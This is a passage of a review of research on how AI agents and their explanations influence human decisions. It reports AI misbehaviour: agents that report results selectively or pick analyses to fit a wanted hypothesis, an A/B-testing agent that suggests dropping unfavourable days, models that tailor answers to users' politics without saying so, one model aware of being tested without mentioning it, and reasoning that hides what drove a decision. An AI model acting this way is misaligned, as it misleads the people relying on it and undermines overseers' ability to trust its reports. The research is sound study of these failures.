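Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% of those who answered the final questionnaire rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The last two percentages are weaker evidence of unawareness than they seem. Textbooks give standard arguments for common statistical methods, so analysts might have used some of them anyway. A person explaining why a method is right also has no particular reason to say who suggested it. Better evidence is Obozrevatel's report that the agent influenced analysts who felt the recommendation was their own about as much as it influenced those who thought the agent had led.

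Both options in each trade-off were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake in the way that shutting down a healthy engine is. For the same reason, the trial could measure who settled each trade-off but not whether the choice was accurate. TecnoAndroid points out that accepting a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not by itself mean giving up one's independence. But the agent gave the analysts the best honest case for only one option, which was picked by a coin flip, and most of them would have chosen the other if the coin had landed the other way.

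The researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect. An ordinary agent may have weaker preferences or set out both options, so 86% is probably too high for everyday work. But the trial may also understate the problem, because its coin flips pushed half the analysts in each direction, and such pushes would roughly cancel out across a profession. A commercial model tends to have the same preferences for all its users. Mediafax reports that the researchers are concerned that several teams could reach similar conclusions because their agents share a preference, rather than because each team judged the evidence independently.

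The trial also covered only one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. As in the laboratory experiments, nothing real was at stake, and analysts may have firmer views about a programme they know well. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their plan for analysing the data only after the first 17 analysts had started. That hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it is another reason to be cautious about the final recommendation.

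The 50 analysts who used the agent took a median of 65 minutes, and three of them made a serious methodological error. Another 11 analysts worked without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, and six of them made such an error. But these 11 had chosen to work that way and had less experience on average, so it is unclear how much of the difference the agent caused. An agent plausibly prevents elementary mistakes. If so, the analysts who used it gained time and accuracy while letting it decide most of the trade-offs.

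One remedy Mediafax lists is to ask for the expert's opinion before the agent gives its own. This may not be enough, because analysts in the trial who had already taken a side still deferred to the agent in most cases where it disagreed with them. Turner suggests standing instructions that make an assistant state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently, so that users would at least see the opposing argument.

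### Averages, totals and opposite trends

The agent in the trial argued openly for its options, so the analysts knew they had a choice. When software makes a choice itself, users may not know about it. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people with no training in data analysis or chart design use ChatGPT to make charts about films or cars, over 60 sessions. Two participants got line charts of film budgets and box-office takings over the years. The charts looked almost identical in design but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged the figures for each year's films in one session and added them up in the other.

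Both charts can be correct. Suppose studios release 100 films in one year that earn an average of $20 million each, and 250 films some years later that earn an average of $12 million each. The average has fallen by 40%, but the total has risen by half, from $2 billion to $3 billion. An investor deciding whether to back a film needs the average, while a cinema chain deciding whether to build more screens needs the total. The type of average also matters, because a few very big hits can pull up the mean while the median film earns less than before.

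Participants had little chance of noticing this. Across the study's 178 charts, ChatGPT justified its design choices only 13 times, and participants tried to verify the data or calculations only three times. Lee and colleagues report that participants were often unaware that ChatGPT had made decisions for them, and did not recognise the alternatives or the trade-offs. Yet they rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5 on average. They also wrote down 11 false conclusions, none copied from ChatGPT. Ten of these came from charts with design faults, so checking ChatGPT's written claims would not have caught them.

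The study had no group working without AI, and some of these novices might have confused averages with totals on their own. It shows that a hidden choice can reverse a conclusion, but it can't show how often this happens because it used two charts as its example.

Specialists can run into the same problem. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, asked an agent to estimate average effects in survey data. The agent reported effects for individuals on every run when it had to use the programming language R, but effects for the population when it had to use Python. Nesta traces the difference to the most popular software libraries in each language. Both answers are valid, but they address different research questions, and few people expect their choice of programming language to affect which question gets answered. In another reanalysis, modelling choices changed the main estimate by up to 100%.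 Nesta's own analysts had found that the data violated core assumptions of the model, but no run of the agent detected this.

### Whether agents narrow the range of methods

Hidden choices would matter more if every AI agent made the same ones. Human researchers make different choices. In an earlier project, 73 teams used identical data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to Claude Code and to OpenAI's agent Codex, 20 times each, and compared the results with those of 20 human teams.

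The researchers conclude that the agents did not settle on a single approach. The human teams ran 342 statistical models, Codex ran 359 and Claude Code ran 1,058. The agents' estimates mostly resembled the human ones, but no agent's model matched a human model on all 174 choices the researchers recorded.

But the number of models is a poor measure of variety, because an agent can run many versions of one idea. Alizadeh and colleagues also measured how similar two models were by dividing the number of choices they shared by the number that appeared in either. The median was about 0.45 among human models and among Claude Code's, but 0.70 among Codex's, so Codex's models were much more uniform than people's. Both agents also narrowed the choice of countries. Claude Code used the 13 countries of a well-known earlier study in half of its runs, compared with a quarter of the human teams. A quarter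 of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's.

Much of Claude Code's variety was also within each run, where it tried 53 models on average. This helps a reader who studies all 53, but most people will look at the main one. Claude Code's main model usually included both the number of immigrants in a country and the rate of new arrivals, which none of the 342 human models did. If hundreds of researchers used the agent and reported its main result, they could all share an unusual choice, even though their files contained a variety of models.

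AI agents can make almost identical choices when a task has conventional defaults. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested two agents from Anthropic and two from OpenAI on six small choices in writing software, such as whether to number records with integers. All four favoured the same options, choosing them in 359 of 360 trials. This is compatible with the variety in the immigration task, because a naming convention matters much less than a choice of countries, but it suggests that how much agents vary depends on the task. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had AI models repeat a research task that 164 human teams had done, and the models' results were distributed differently from the teams'.

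### Prompts that change the verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues then changed the prompt. Describing the agent as a researcher who believed that immigration reduces support for social policy did not detectably change its estimates or verdicts. Another prompt told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. With this prompt, Claude Code concluded in 18 of 20 runs that the data supported the hypothesis, up from two, although its estimates hardly changed. Codex reached that conclusion in five runs, up from three.

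The researchers think Claude Code's reversal happened mainly because fewer of its plans included a rule, set in advance, for which results would count as support. But their counts show that this can't be the whole explanation. Under the ordinary prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule found support. Under the new prompt, 12 runs had no rule, so at least six of the 18 favourable verdicts came from the eight runs that had one. Setting a rule in advance gives little protection if the agent already knows which answer the user wants when it writes the rule.

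Users do ask for such answers. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare versions of a product. Experimenters wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent suggested tricks to produce them, such as removing the days with unfavourable readings. The paper advises basing launch decisions on measures, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment begins.

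Beliefs in a prompt had a much stronger effect in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) than in the study by Alizadeh and colleagues. Giving agents opposing personas was enough to produce different and often opposite conclusions from the same data in four fields of research. Miao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the analyst, while Alizadeh and colleagues used Opus 4.7 for Claude Code. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) finds that the latest models are harder to steer with personas, so the choice of model may explain part of the difference between the two results, although the prompts differed too.

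A model that resists personas may still report results selectively. In *Inference after coding agents*, an agent with a pro-immigration prompt tested six outcomes and reported the one about responsibility for the unemployed. The agent wrote in its log that it chose this outcome because it had "the clearest negative estimate". It was about 2.4 times as likely to select this analysis when the result was statistically significant. Correcting for that raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, still below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Even if such logs are faithful, someone who read only the result would not have known that it needed correcting.

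## Experiments on explaining a recommendation

If a result shown alone hides the choices behind it, one remedy is to add an explanation, which is information about why the system produced that result. Explanations are meant to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. For example, a judge may learn that a high risk score rests mainly on a pending case. If she knows that the prosecutor has just dropped that case, she can disregard the score.

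Researchers have tested several kinds of explanation. Feature highlights show which facts raised or lowered an output. Suppose a model gives the average used car a 50% chance of costing more than $15,000 and gives one car a 70% chance. The highlights might show that the car's low mileage added 30 percentage points and its age subtracted 10. A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. It gives no reasons, but it can help people decide which answers to check. A written rationale is a short argument for the recommendation, and language models can now write one for almost any recommendation.

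### What would confirm the hope

Higher trust in a system would not confirm the hope. More agreement with it would not either, since people could be agreeing with its mistakes. Even a gain in accuracy would not be enough. In an invented example, a system advises on 1,000 two-option decisions and is right 800 times.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 800 | 640 (80%) | 720 (90%) |
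| Wrong advice accepted, of 200 | 80 (40%) | 115 (57.5%) |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 760 | 805 |

With the explanation, people get 45 more decisions right because they are more willing to accept advice and most of it is right. They are no better at telling right advice from wrong, since a d' calculated from the two acceptance rates is 1.09 in both columns, and they make 35 more mistakes by following wrong advice.

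The size of the gain depends on how good the advice is. Let *a* be the share of advice that is right, and suppose an explanation raises the acceptance of right advice by *r* and of wrong advice by *w*. Accuracy then changes by

*a* × *r* − (1 − *a*) × *w*.

In the example, accuracy rises by 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.175 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. If the advice had been right only half the time, the same explanation would have lowered accuracy by almost four points. An explanation that only persuades can therefore look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another because the researchers chose different error rates. For explanations to work as hoped, *w* must be negative, meaning that people accept less of the wrong advice, and this must not come from rejecting advice across the board.

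### The cost of checking

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) lists their study as one of five in which explanations did little to reduce overreliance. The paper suggests that people mostly decide by quick mental shortcuts instead of working through the reasons. It tests cognitive forcing, which uses interface steps to make people think before they see or accept advice.

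Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can help when they make checking the advice easier than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier reading comprehension experiment that did not meet this condition. People could check the answer by reading the passage themselves or by examining the system's summary and explanation. Vasconcelos points out that both were equally hard, so it is no surprise that people accepted the system's answer.

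A rough calculation shows why the effort of checking matters. Suppose someone thinks the advice is wrong 20% of the time and a mistake would cost her 50 cents. A check that always catches the mistake is then worth 10 cents to her. If she values her time at 20 cents a minute, she should check only if it takes less than 30 seconds. Without an explanation, she can check only by doing the task herself, which takes a minute, so she accepts the advice. She would still accept it unchecked if the explanation took a minute to verify, but she would check an explanation that took 15 seconds.

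This can also explain what Bansal and colleagues found. People don't verify an explanation that is hard to check, but it may still make the system seem more competent. If the explanation leads the same person to believe that only 5% of the advice is wrong, a check is worth 2.5 cents to her, or less than eight seconds of her time. She would then skip even the 15-second check and accept more of the advice, whether right or wrong. To confirm this, someone would have to measure how long people needed to verify the explanations in that study.

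*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw only the system's answer got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw a rationale from a language model got 72.5%. The rationale group accepted 89.2% of the system's correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, both the highest rates among the four groups.

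These figures imply that the system was right on about 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers would have done better by always following them, while people who saw the rationale did better than the system. This is the hoped-for pattern, probably because finding a flaw in an argument about a short passage is easier than solving the question from scratch.

Accuracy also depended on the form of the explanation, and was only 55.5% with explanations from experts and 47.0% with confidence scores. But the reported statistics suggest that each group had only about 20 people, so the true gain from rationales could be much smaller or larger. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

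*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) reports a large classification experiment in which people saw a model's prediction with rationales that varied in how persuasive they were. None of the rationales made a meaningful difference to people's accuracy compared with the prediction alone, and there was evidence that they increased reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions.

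The two results are compatible if the tasks differ in how easily people can check an argument. Everything someone needs to judge an LSAT answer is on the page. A prediction usually rests on patterns in many other cases, which the reader can't see. Someone who reads that a car is cheap because of its mileage, for example, can't check how much the mileage should count.

### Written rationales in an innovation challenge

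Researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington tested rationales on real applications to an innovation challenge. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 entries. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the entries came from a health challenge run by MIT Solve in 2024, and 72 of the evaluators were experts. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only the recommendation, and the rest saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

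*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the study by the consultancy Okoone, reports that evaluators agreed with the model about 75% of the time when they saw its advice, with or without a rationale, compared with 54% when they saw no advice. Advice therefore changed about one decision in five. Rationales made the most difference when the model recommended rejection. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that evaluators who saw rationales were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including for entries that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. Okoone adds that these evaluators also let fewer weak entries through.

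The rationales therefore led evaluators to pass fewer weak ideas but reject more good ones. That trade-off may be a bad one in an early round, because a weak idea that gets through takes some of a later reviewer's time, while a rejected idea may never get a second look. If losing a good idea is five times as bad as passing a weak one, an evaluator should pass anything with more than a 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%, chance of being good. If a rationale persuades her to reject an idea with a 30% chance of being good, she makes the wrong decision by her own values, even though the idea would probably have failed. Okoone notes that the researchers think the same caution could be useful in fraud detection or compliance, where letting a bad case through is more serious.

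To explain why rationales had more influence on rejections, the researchers point to negativity bias, people's tendency to give bad news more weight than good. The task may also have contributed. One serious flaw can justify rejecting an idea, so a short text can make a complete case against it, while a case for passing it has to cover every criterion. A rationale also gives a hesitant evaluator something to cite. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) makes a similar point about AI summaries of market feedback, which a team can easily quote selectively to support what it already wanted to do.

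Lane and colleagues found that people followed rationales more when the text was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. The later version of the paper, which Wright quotes, concludes that people relied on the text instead of checking for themselves. This fits the calculation about effort, because reading a paragraph about why a health project will fail takes a minute, but finding out whether the paragraph is right could take days.

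The two versions of the paper differ on whether recommendations with rationales improved decisions. The 2025 version reports that recommendations led to better screening than no AI, with or without rationales, and that adding rationales did not improve quality further. The version that Wright quotes reports that only bare recommendations improved decisions. Both versions support the conclusion that rationales increased compliance without improving decisions. It is less certain that rationales cancelled the benefit of the advice.

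The study measured agreement and accuracy, and it defined accuracy as matching the views of four experts. Nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded, and experts can be too harsh on unusual ideas. Because there were only 48 entries, the model can have wrongly rejected only a limited number, and a few unusually convincing rationales could account for much of the effect. The study also had fewer participants than the roughly 400 planned in its registration with the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance.

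In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, too, the group that saw a recommendation with an explanation had the largest change in threshold, although there the change was towards saying yes. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that added explanations could also do harm when doctors and laypeople judged skin lesions.

### Trust and responsibility

Vered, Livni and colleagues, in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested explanations in a simulated radiology task and in Coloured Trails, a game in which players trade coloured chips to cross a board. Explanations shortened the time people took and often improved accuracy. But they did not reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong, and sometimes increased it.

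A hospital would be wrong to count such explanations as a safeguard against the system's errors, though that is often why they are required. If it measured only time and accuracy, it would consider them a success.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied why explanations might fail in this way. They asked 200 people online whether each of 12 used cars cost more or less than $15,000. People answered, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. Of the 200, 102 also saw feature highlights. The system was originally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of the data it received so that it would be right on only half the cars, no better than chance. Nobody told the participants how well they or the system were doing.

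The researchers counted harmful switches, in which people gave up a correct answer for the system's wrong one, and helpful switches, in which they gave up a wrong answer for the system's correct one. People made an average of 1.0 harmful switches and 0.6 helpful ones, so consulting the system left them with an average of 0.4 fewer correct answers out of 12.

Matschak and colleagues then asked people how transparent and competent the system seemed, and how responsible they thought it was for the outcome. They used a statistical model to separate the direct link between transparency and harmful switches from the indirect links through trust and responsibility.

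| Link between perceived transparency and harmful switches | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the system's competence | +0.211 |
| Through giving the system more responsibility | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Overall, people who found the system more transparent followed its wrong advice more often. They also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and these attitudes went with more harmful switches. Among people with the same trust and the same view of who was responsible, those who found the system more transparent made fewer harmful switches. The link between holding the system responsible and making harmful switches matches what Skitka found in the flight task.

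The study is weaker evidence about explanations than about feelings of understanding. The researchers controlled who saw the highlights, but not who found the system transparent. The experiment does not establish that highlights made people follow more wrong advice, because the plain correlation between seeing highlights and making harmful switches was only 0.105. With 200 people, it would have to be about 0.14 to be statistically significant.

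Another problem is that people answered the questions about trust after they had judged all 12 cars. Someone who had just followed the system several times may have rated it as competent partly to justify having done so, in which case the switches would have caused the trust. Asking about trust halfway through and then counting only the later switches would help to settle this.

The idea of opposing effects could still explain why many experiments find almost no average effect, since an explanation may help people who examine it and mislead people who take it as a sign of quality. It also suggests that asking users whether they understand a system is a poor test of an explanation, because their answers may partly reflect how much they trust the system.

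### Explanations that reveal a trade-off

All the experiments so far treat an explanation as a way to find errors. An explanation can also show what a recommendation gives up, even when the recommendation is sound by the system's own measure. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this with people who played lenders and used an AI's predictions of who would default. People were more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white, even though following the recommendation would have made the most profit.

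An accuracy score based on repayment would count many of those overrides as mistakes. But the people who made them may have understood the decision better than those who followed the advice, because they saw that profit conflicted with equal treatment and chose to give up some profit. In such a case, an explanation can improve understanding of a trade-off while lowering measured performance.

However, people did not always want to see the trade-off. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. The avoidance faded when the explanations were purely financial or left out the borrowers' demographics, which supports that interpretation. Offering an explanation at the click of a button may therefore do little for people who have a reason to avoid it.

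A further experiment by Chan found that people also undervalued explanations that would have made them more accurate. These explanations were useful when combined with information only the participant had, but participants did not anticipate how they would combine the two. Demand for explanations is therefore a poor guide to their value, since people may skip a helpful explanation because they don't foresee its use, or avoid one they expect to be uncomfortable.

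People who see a sign of bias may not know what to do about it. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender rather than information relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate, and the explanations did not make decisions fairer. A highlight can show that a system used gender without showing that the recommendation is wrong or how a fair system would have decided. Someone who overrides every recommendation that has a suspicious highlight will reject some good ones and accept biased ones that lack such a highlight.

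*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a better result for decisions about parole, the early release of prisoners. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations, so they could set how biased each recommendation was and in which direction. Explanations about fairness may work better than highlights because the user does not have to infer the problem from a word such as "she". But the simulation meant that the researchers knew exactly how much bias there was to explain, which is difficult to know in real systems. They acknowledge that this limits how far the findings apply to such systems.

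### What the pooled results add

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Suppose doctors get 70% of cases right, a system gets 90%, and doctors using the system get 85%. The system has helped the doctors, but they have rejected some of its correct answers. An explanation that helped people recognise when the system was right should make such rejections less common, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with explanations and those without.

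Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, examined the effect of explanations using 33 studies from 27 articles. Haag measured effects in standard deviations, which makes different tasks comparable. Advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice without an explanation (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 is about one percentage point.

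Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or reporting distorted the result. Researchers often reported too little about how they had assigned people to groups, or excluded participants after assignment. The added gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and the confidence interval included zero.

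Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk of bias, so their larger gains could come from the tasks they used. In the comparison with no help at all, however, studies at low risk found a larger benefit (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37). There is therefore good evidence that the advice itself helps, but it is doubtful that explaining it helps further.

Haag measured the share of all decisions that people got right, which can rise when an explanation is merely persuasive. An average gain of 0.09 could mean that people became slightly better at catching errors or slightly more willing to accept advice that was mostly right. Separating the two would require every study to report separately how often people accepted right advice and wrong advice, as the LSAT experiment did.

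The analysis also covers only some kinds of explanation, including feature highlights, similar past cases, and counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the system to give a different answer. None of these worked significantly better than the others. The analysis does not cover written rationales as a separate type, so the evidence on them still comes from a few individual experiments with conflicting results.

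Most of the variation in Haag's comparison came from five unusual results among the 68 estimates. Removing them cut the share of variation not due to chance from 50% to 15% and left the average at 0.10. Explanations therefore seem to make little difference in most of these experiments and a larger difference, good or bad, in a few. Haag grouped the studies by type of explanation, but the LSAT result suggests that grouping them by how easily people could check the advice would be more informative.

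## Tests of the reasoning that language models display

An explanation can be easy to check and still have little to do with how the system reached its answer. In the innovation challenge, for example, GPT-4's rationales could sway evaluators whether or not those rationales reported why it had rejected an entry. A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, called a chain of thought, or answer first and explain afterwards. In both cases the text may leave out what produced the answer.

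A model's stated reasoning is faithful if it describes what produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces the reader. Suppose a model recommends detaining a defendant because the prosecutor asked for it, but gives as its reason that the defendant has missed court twice. The judge may find this plausible, and it may even be a good argument for detention, but it is unfaithful. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) likewise separates faithfulness from validity, or whether the reasoning is sound.

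### The planted-hint test

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. They keep the cases in which the model switched to B, since the hint probably changed the answer, and count how often the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

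In an invented example, a model answers 500 four-option questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint towards an option it didn't choose the first time. With the hint, it keeps its answer on 380 questions, switches to the hinted option on 100 and switches to one of the two remaining options on 20. If its reasoning mentions the hint in 40 of the 100 cases, the faithfulness rate is 40%. But the model also seems to change some answers by chance, since it made 20 switches to options that weren't hinted. If chance switches are spread evenly across the three other options, about ten of the 100 switches to the hinted option also happened by chance, and the rate is closer to 40 out of 90, or 44%.

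Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts the history of testing whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as an expert's suggested answer could sway models whose reasoning never mentioned them. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six types of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

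Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a statement that the model had chosen the same option before. The last two hints are closer to ordinary conversations, where users state opinions and the text includes the model's earlier answers.

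DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice its earlier rate. Young's hints were more explicit, and the scoring may have been more lenient. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three scoring methods to the same reasoning texts, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the professor hint, the rate was 97.3% with a method that began by searching for words such as "professor", but 53.9% when an AI judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A model can mention the professor but attribute its answer to something else. A single faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an acknowledgement.

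Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Any short text leaves out most of a model's computation, and in some models other measures rated as faithful more than half of the texts that the test had classed as unfaithful. The model may have used both the hint and the steps it wrote down, so there is good reason not to treat those steps as invented. But someone deciding whether to follow the advice needs to know about the hint more than about most of the other steps, because the answer would have been different without the hint.

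Many users also see less of a model's output than researchers do. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

### Newer models and more realistic influences

Newer models do very well on some versions of the test. *VisualTrust* (2026) asked models questions about videos with misleading claims on the screen. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the wrong answer that the claim supported 5.0% of the time without the claim and 30.6% of the time with it. In 99 of 100 sampled cases where the answer flipped, the reasoning cited the claim as grounds for the new answer, so a reader could have seen what went wrong. An on-screen claim is ordinary evidence about a video, though, so the model could cite it like any other fact.

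A user's political leaning, by contrast, is not evidence about the right policy. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies …* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, acknowledged tailoring their answers to such leanings. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model learns whether the user is liberal or conservative. The model either read a summary of the leaning in the user's message or had to infer it from emails or browsing history.

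All 15 models were less likely to acknowledge in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor an answer when they had to infer the user's leaning. They were also less likely to do so when the information came from a tool, such as one that fetches emails, than when it came from the user's message. Instructing the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models but widened it in four. Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna look for tailored answers. It scored at most 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and seeing the reasoning raised its score by no more than 0.02.

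The study probably counts some answers as tailored that were not. Each scenario had two sides, so a model that ignored the user's leaning but took a side would match it about half the time. The actual match rates were 43% to 58%. The models had not committed to a side without the cue, which makes coincidence less likely but does not rule it out. Matches were rarest when the model had to infer the leaning from a tool's output, so acknowledgements may be missing there partly because the leaning had less influence.

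Developers' reports on their newest models are mixed. Anthropic describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of what the model then does. But it found that Mythos 5 was sometimes aware of being tested or graded without mentioning it. Written reasoning can predict a model's next step and still leave out something that influenced that step.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such influences in hiring, loan and university admissions decisions by seven slightly older models. They changed one detail at a time and searched for details that affected decisions but rarely appeared among the stated reasons. Two of the loan applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, reasoning that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem,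 and approved the other, reasoning that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. Borderline decisions can also flip by chance, and citing religion in those cases would have been inaccurate, so the 12.4% figure may understate how faithful the reasoning was. The overall difference in approval rates is too consistent to be due to chance.

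A loan officer could still check whether the debt ratio was correct and whether it was a good reason to refuse the loan, because an unfaithful argument is as easy to check as a faithful one. But she would also conclude that the model put debt ahead of creditworthiness, when a model that consistently did so would have rejected both applications. Unless the reasoning is faithful, someone has to compare decisions across many cases to find out which consideration the model put first, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. Anthropic has also developed tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and reports that they make dishonest reasoning easier to detect.

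### How people read the reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reasoning helps people who can't easily solve a problem themselves. The 125 participants, all with a high-school education, saw DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Half the answers were wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the two acceptance rates.

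| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity, d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but in their data, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. This group's overall accuracy equalled that of people who saw arguments on both sides. Each group had 25 people, so most of these differences could be due to chance, and even the best groups were right only 60% of the time.

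The participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after seeing R1's answers, so it could not report how R1 had reached them. Participants were therefore more likely to feel that they understood R1's process after reading a plausible argument than after reading the reasoning text, which might have reflected that process.

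Readers are also poor at noticing what a text leaves out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 people an AI's moral judgement with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People flagged 69.0% of texts with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those that skipped an important step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound texts, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.75 for omissions. A confident tone made people less likely to flag errors. People in this experiment could compare the reasoning with the picture and story that the AI was judging. Someone who reads a single loan decision has nothing similar to check it against, and so can't tell that religion affected it.

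Even faithful reasoning can't include facts the system never had. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to predict whether 40 job candidates should be hired. For the last 20, participants also saw a rating of the candidate's personality, which they knew the AI did not have. They made their own decision first, then saw the AI's recommendation with no, brief or extensive reasoning, and could change their decision.

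When people had the personality rating, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if its reasoning was hidden and 81.7% if they saw extensive reasoning. The rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but by only 15.0 with extensive reasoning. Part of that difference may be because reasoning had already helped people slightly before they got the rating. Brief reasoning had a similar effect on agreement, so shortening the reasoning is unlikely to solve the problem. An argument that covers education and experience can seem complete, and a reader who accepts it may give too little weight to what only she knows. She may even adopt its wording, as many analysts in Anthropic's trial did with their agent's arguments.

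### Advisers who share a person's decision or reasons

These experiments scored answers or reasoning against a standard, but many trade-offs have no correct answer. For such trade-offs, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether people want an adviser that shares their decision or one that shares their reasons, in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They measured 121 people's values with a questionnaire and gave them eight dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation.

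For someone who values caring for others above achievement, one AI adviser recommended going to the party because being there shows care. Another recommended going because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask.

| Adviser | Share of choices |
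|---|---|
| Matches the person's reasons only | 40% |
| Matches both decision and reasons | 31% |
| Matches the decision only | 29% |

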